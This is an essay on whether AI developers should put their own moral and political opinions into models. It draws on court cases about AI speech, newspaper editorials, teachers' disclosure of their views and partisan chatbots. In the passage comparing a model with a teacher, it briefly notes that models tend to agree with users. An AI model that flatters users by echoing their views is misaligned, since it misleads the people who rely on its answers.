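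Barthold relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws as a whole. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because neither lower court had worked out everything the laws covered and compared the unconstitutional applications with the constitutional ones.

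The majority did explain to those courts that a platform exercises editorial judgment, much as a newspaper does, when it arranges other people's posts in its main feed according to its own standards. It added that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance." Texas was therefore unlikely to succeed in applying its law to feeds such as YouTube's homepage.

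*Moody* concerned posts written by people, not text written by a model. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* quotes a footnote in which Justice Elena Kagan also set aside feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply none of the platform's own standards. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes further doubts from other justices. Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what counts as hateful. Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, asked whether an AI algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a person's.

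Barrett's question suggests that a company has a stronger claim to protection for an opinion it chose than for a leaning it never noticed. If executives write that factory farming is wrong and engineers train the model to say so, the model's answer carries out a human decision. A model that copies each user's politics may have the weakest claim to be expressing its developer's message. EPIC, a privacy organization that supported the government's side in a case about social media feeds, reports that the court called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) disputes that reasoning and criticizes an August ruling from San Jose for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

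### Later cases about AI output

Courts have given no definitive guidance on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (July 2026). *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) describes two cases that came close to settling the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled in January 2026. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, without addressing whether ChatGPT's output was protected speech.

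xAI tried to get an answer in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law that required developers to guard against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act." The company argued that the state could not alter "xAI's message," according to the radio station KYGO. In the same complaint, xAI described Grok as built "to answer only evidence and reason," as Mealey’s *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) reports. A newspaper can consistently claim both editorial freedom and objectivity, so this needn't hurt xAI in court. But it means that the company was defending its right to a message while denying that the message had an ideology. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the state replaced the law in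 May, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Those steps left xAI's argument largely untested.

In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) thinks existing law protects many chatbot answers, because courts ask whether words communicate something and have never required a human author. He and Dobson Santiago both stress readers' rights. At a September panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), EPIC's Megan Iorio took a middle position, saying that some of a developer's choices are expressive but many are not, and that the difficulty is telling them apart.

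### A right to speak and a reason to speak

A company's right to speak protects it from the government, but doesn't show that it ought to say anything. Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people can have a right to do things they shouldn't. A man may have a legal right to campaign for a racist candidate, and his neighbors may still be right to tell him he shouldn't. Readers' rights don't give a developer a reason to state its opinions either, because they protect access to balanced answers as much as to partisan ones.

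Newspapers have this choice too. In October 2024, *The Washington Post* announced that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, argued that endorsements change few votes but make readers think the paper is biased. More than 200,000 subscribers canceled, many of them convinced that Bezos was trying to please Donald Trump. The *Post* had a First Amendment right to endorse Kamala Harris, as its editorial staff had planned, but that right couldn't settle whether the decision not to was wise or cowardly.

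A company can also state its opinions without using its model. When Anthropic objected to possible military uses of its technology, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case in public, so Claude did not have to repeat it to people who wanted help with unrelated tasks. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views.

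A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer that trained its politics into its model would make it easier for the government to argue this.

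The comparison with newspapers supports keeping opinions separate, as editorials are, more than it supports building them into a model's default behavior. Most papers label their editorials and keep them apart from the news, so readers can get the news without the paper's opinions. A model could do something similar by giving the company's opinion only when a user asks for it, and attributing it to the company.

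### The teacher who gives an opinion

Teachers have argued for decades about whether to share their own opinions with students. In *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), Thomas Kelly described four roles a teacher can take. The right-hand column shows how each role would apply to an AI model.

| Kelly's role | What the teacher does | What a model asked about factory farming would do |
|---|---|---|
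| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps controversial issues out of class | Decline to discuss it |
| Exclusive partiality | Tries to bring students to one view | Argue that it is wrong and leave out good replies |
| Neutral impartiality | Leads a fair discussion and keeps quiet about her own view | Set out the case on each side |
| Committed impartiality | States her view and gives rival views a fair hearing | Give the company's view and the best case against it |

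Kelly preferred committed impartiality. He thought students should see an adult hold a conviction and still take opponents seriously, and a teacher who hides her convictions can't show them that. He knew that students might simply copy a teacher who shared her views, so he wanted teachers to praise well-argued dissent, criticize their own position in front of the class, and challenge students who repeated it.

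The classroom evidence is fairly reassuring but doesn't quite test Kelly's proposal. For *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied about a thousand high school students and their teachers in three Midwestern states. The teachers disagreed about whether to share their views, but most students thought it was fine as long as the teacher didn't push those views on them. Hess and McAvoy were more worried about what they called political seepage, the jokes and sarcastic remarks that reveal a teacher's politics without inviting a reply. Students' comfort is weak evidence that they weren't influenced, since people often don't notice when they are.

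Research on colleges measures influence more directly. Mack Mariani and Gordon Hewitt (2008) found little evidence that the politics of a college's faculty changed students' politics, although they didn't examine which professors disclosed their views. April Kelly-Woessner and Matthew Woessner (2006) found that students in American political science classes gave lower ratings to professors whose politics seemed further from their own. An openly opinionated model might likewise lose the trust of people who disagree with it, and these are the people its arguments would most have to persuade.

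A model has an easier task than a teacher in one respect. Students can't leave the room and may suspect that agreeing with the teacher will improve their grades, while most users of AI models are adults who can end the conversation.

The comparison with a teacher also fails in ways that matter more. In a class of 25, a student who disagrees with the teacher may hear a classmate say so first, but a user is usually alone with the model. A teacher also sees the same students for months and can encourage a quiet one to speak. If a student finds a flaw in her argument against factory farming, she can admit it and teach the subject differently next year. When a user finds the same flaw, the model may concede the point, but the next user gets the original answer, and the company doesn't learn of the objection unless someone there collects it. The concession may not mean much either, because models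 tend to agree with users.

A developer could partly fix this by publishing its position on factory farming, inviting objections, and reporting every year which objections had changed the model's answer.

### Models with a declared side

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe offers a reason to want many opinionated models. She thinks political conflict is permanent, and that a consensus presented as above politics hides the people it excludes. Under what she calls agonistic pluralism, opponents fight openly over policy but treat one another as adversaries with a right to take part, not as enemies to destroy. Buyl and colleagues cite her to explain why they measured how models differ without judging which were neutral. For Mouffe's followers, a market with openly socialist and openly conservative models could be healthier than one where every model is presented as apolitical.

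Some companies already sell models to one political side. Brookings found Gab's Arya the most conservative of seven chatbots on both scales of the Political Compass. It rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. But when the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions. Some of those changes may only have been between "agree" and "strongly agree," but a user who wants a consistent conservative opinion might not get one.

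Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on Perplexity, an AI search service. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning. Yet it scored more liberal on both scales of the Political Compass and came out as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. Anyone who chose it for its politics was probably allowing for a conservative bias in its answers, when the tests showed a liberal one.

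Teuken's developers are honest but vague when they promise European values. They trained the model in all 24 official languages of the European Union, but a Swedish Green and a Polish Catholic conservative would still disagree about abortion. The conservative might not guess from the phrase "European values" that Teuken's answers in French and Spanish stood out as progressive.

Andrew Hall (2025), in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, proposes offering different political perspectives within one product. A user who asked whether the state should restrict gender-affirming care for minors would first get a neutral answer, and could then choose to see the question through, for example, an LGBTQ+ rights lens or a conservative social values lens. Hall built a rough prototype with Google's Gemini. He also considered two alternatives. Showing two perspectives side by side might annoy people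 with too much text, and asking users to pick a viewpoint in advance would be cumbersome because most conversations aren't political.

In Hall's design, the company declares the viewpoints without endorsing any of them. This works well against hidden bias, because users can see the bias and choose it. It doesn't help a company that thinks factory farming is wrong and wants to say so, since that opinion would become one of several lenses users can choose. Somebody also has to write the lenses. Hall warns that they could turn into caricatures and suggests letting political groups help create them. A reader of his post asked why the prototype offered only five lenses, with no Green or social democrat.

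### Echo chambers or one shared default

If people choose models that agree with them, declared viewpoints could push political camps apart. The drawback of one shared default is that it can move everyone in the same direction. In a hypothetical example, two equally large groups rate a wealth tax from 0 to 100, with opponents averaging 40 and supporters 60, and each model moves its users three points in the direction it leans. If each group uses a model that agrees with it, the averages become 37 and 63. If both use one model that favors the tax, they become 43 and 63.

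| Models in use | Opponents | Supporters | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| One shared model that favors the tax | 43 | 63 | 53 | 20 |
| Two declared models, each used by its own side | 37 | 63 | 50 | 26 |
| Two declared models, with a quarter of each side using the other's | 38.5 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The shared model shifts the whole public toward the tax but leaves the camps as far apart as before. With two declared models, the average stays at 50, but only because the audiences are the same size and the models are equally persuasive. If the model that favors the tax had 70% of the users, the average would still move 1.2 points toward the tax. A shared model that didn't lean would avoid both problems, to the extent that a developer can build one.

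Mouffe's argument requires adversaries to meet, so it needs something like the last row of the table, or better. Hall cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though these left them less informed. But in his work with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, supporters of both parties liked neutral answers best, even over answers that favored their own side. People may want neutrality when judging an answer and agreement when chatting. Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives to mainstream models because they would deepen existing divisions. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has followed users of rival partisan models long enough to measure the effect.

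Diversity is also difficult to produce. Truth Search shows that a new brand can inherit the political lean of the system it is built on, and few companies can afford to build a leading model from scratch. Even a market with dozens of liberal and conservative models might not include one that reflected the views of a small religious community.

### Condemning slavery and backing a party

Developers already stand behind some moral opinions. When a model says slavery is wrong, it states a view that its company holds and will defend, and hardly anyone objects. The arguments for openly held opinions are much weaker when it comes to endorsing a political party, so a company's stance on slavery is no reason for it to endorse one.

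Almost no informed person now defends slavery, so the company can condemn it without dismissing the views of many equally informed people. Doing so also gives the company's staff no advantage over other citizens, because no election depends on the question. But every major party has millions of well-informed opponents, and a model that backed a party by default would help decide who governs.

Parties also bundle their opinions into platforms. Suppose a platform contains 20 positions, and the company is 90% confident of each. If the positions were independent, the chance that all 20 were right would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. Endorsing a party doesn't commit anyone to its whole platform, but a model that argued for the whole platform would have to defend positions its company had never examined, and the platform might change at the next party convention.

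Opposition to factory farming falls between these cases. It is a single moral claim that a company can study, and people in any party can accept it. But it is contested, and some farmers would lose their livelihoods if factory farming were banned. The company could publish its case under its own name, and its model could give that view, along with the best argument against it, to anyone who asked what the company thinks. The model would not bring it up with someone who only wanted a chicken recipe.
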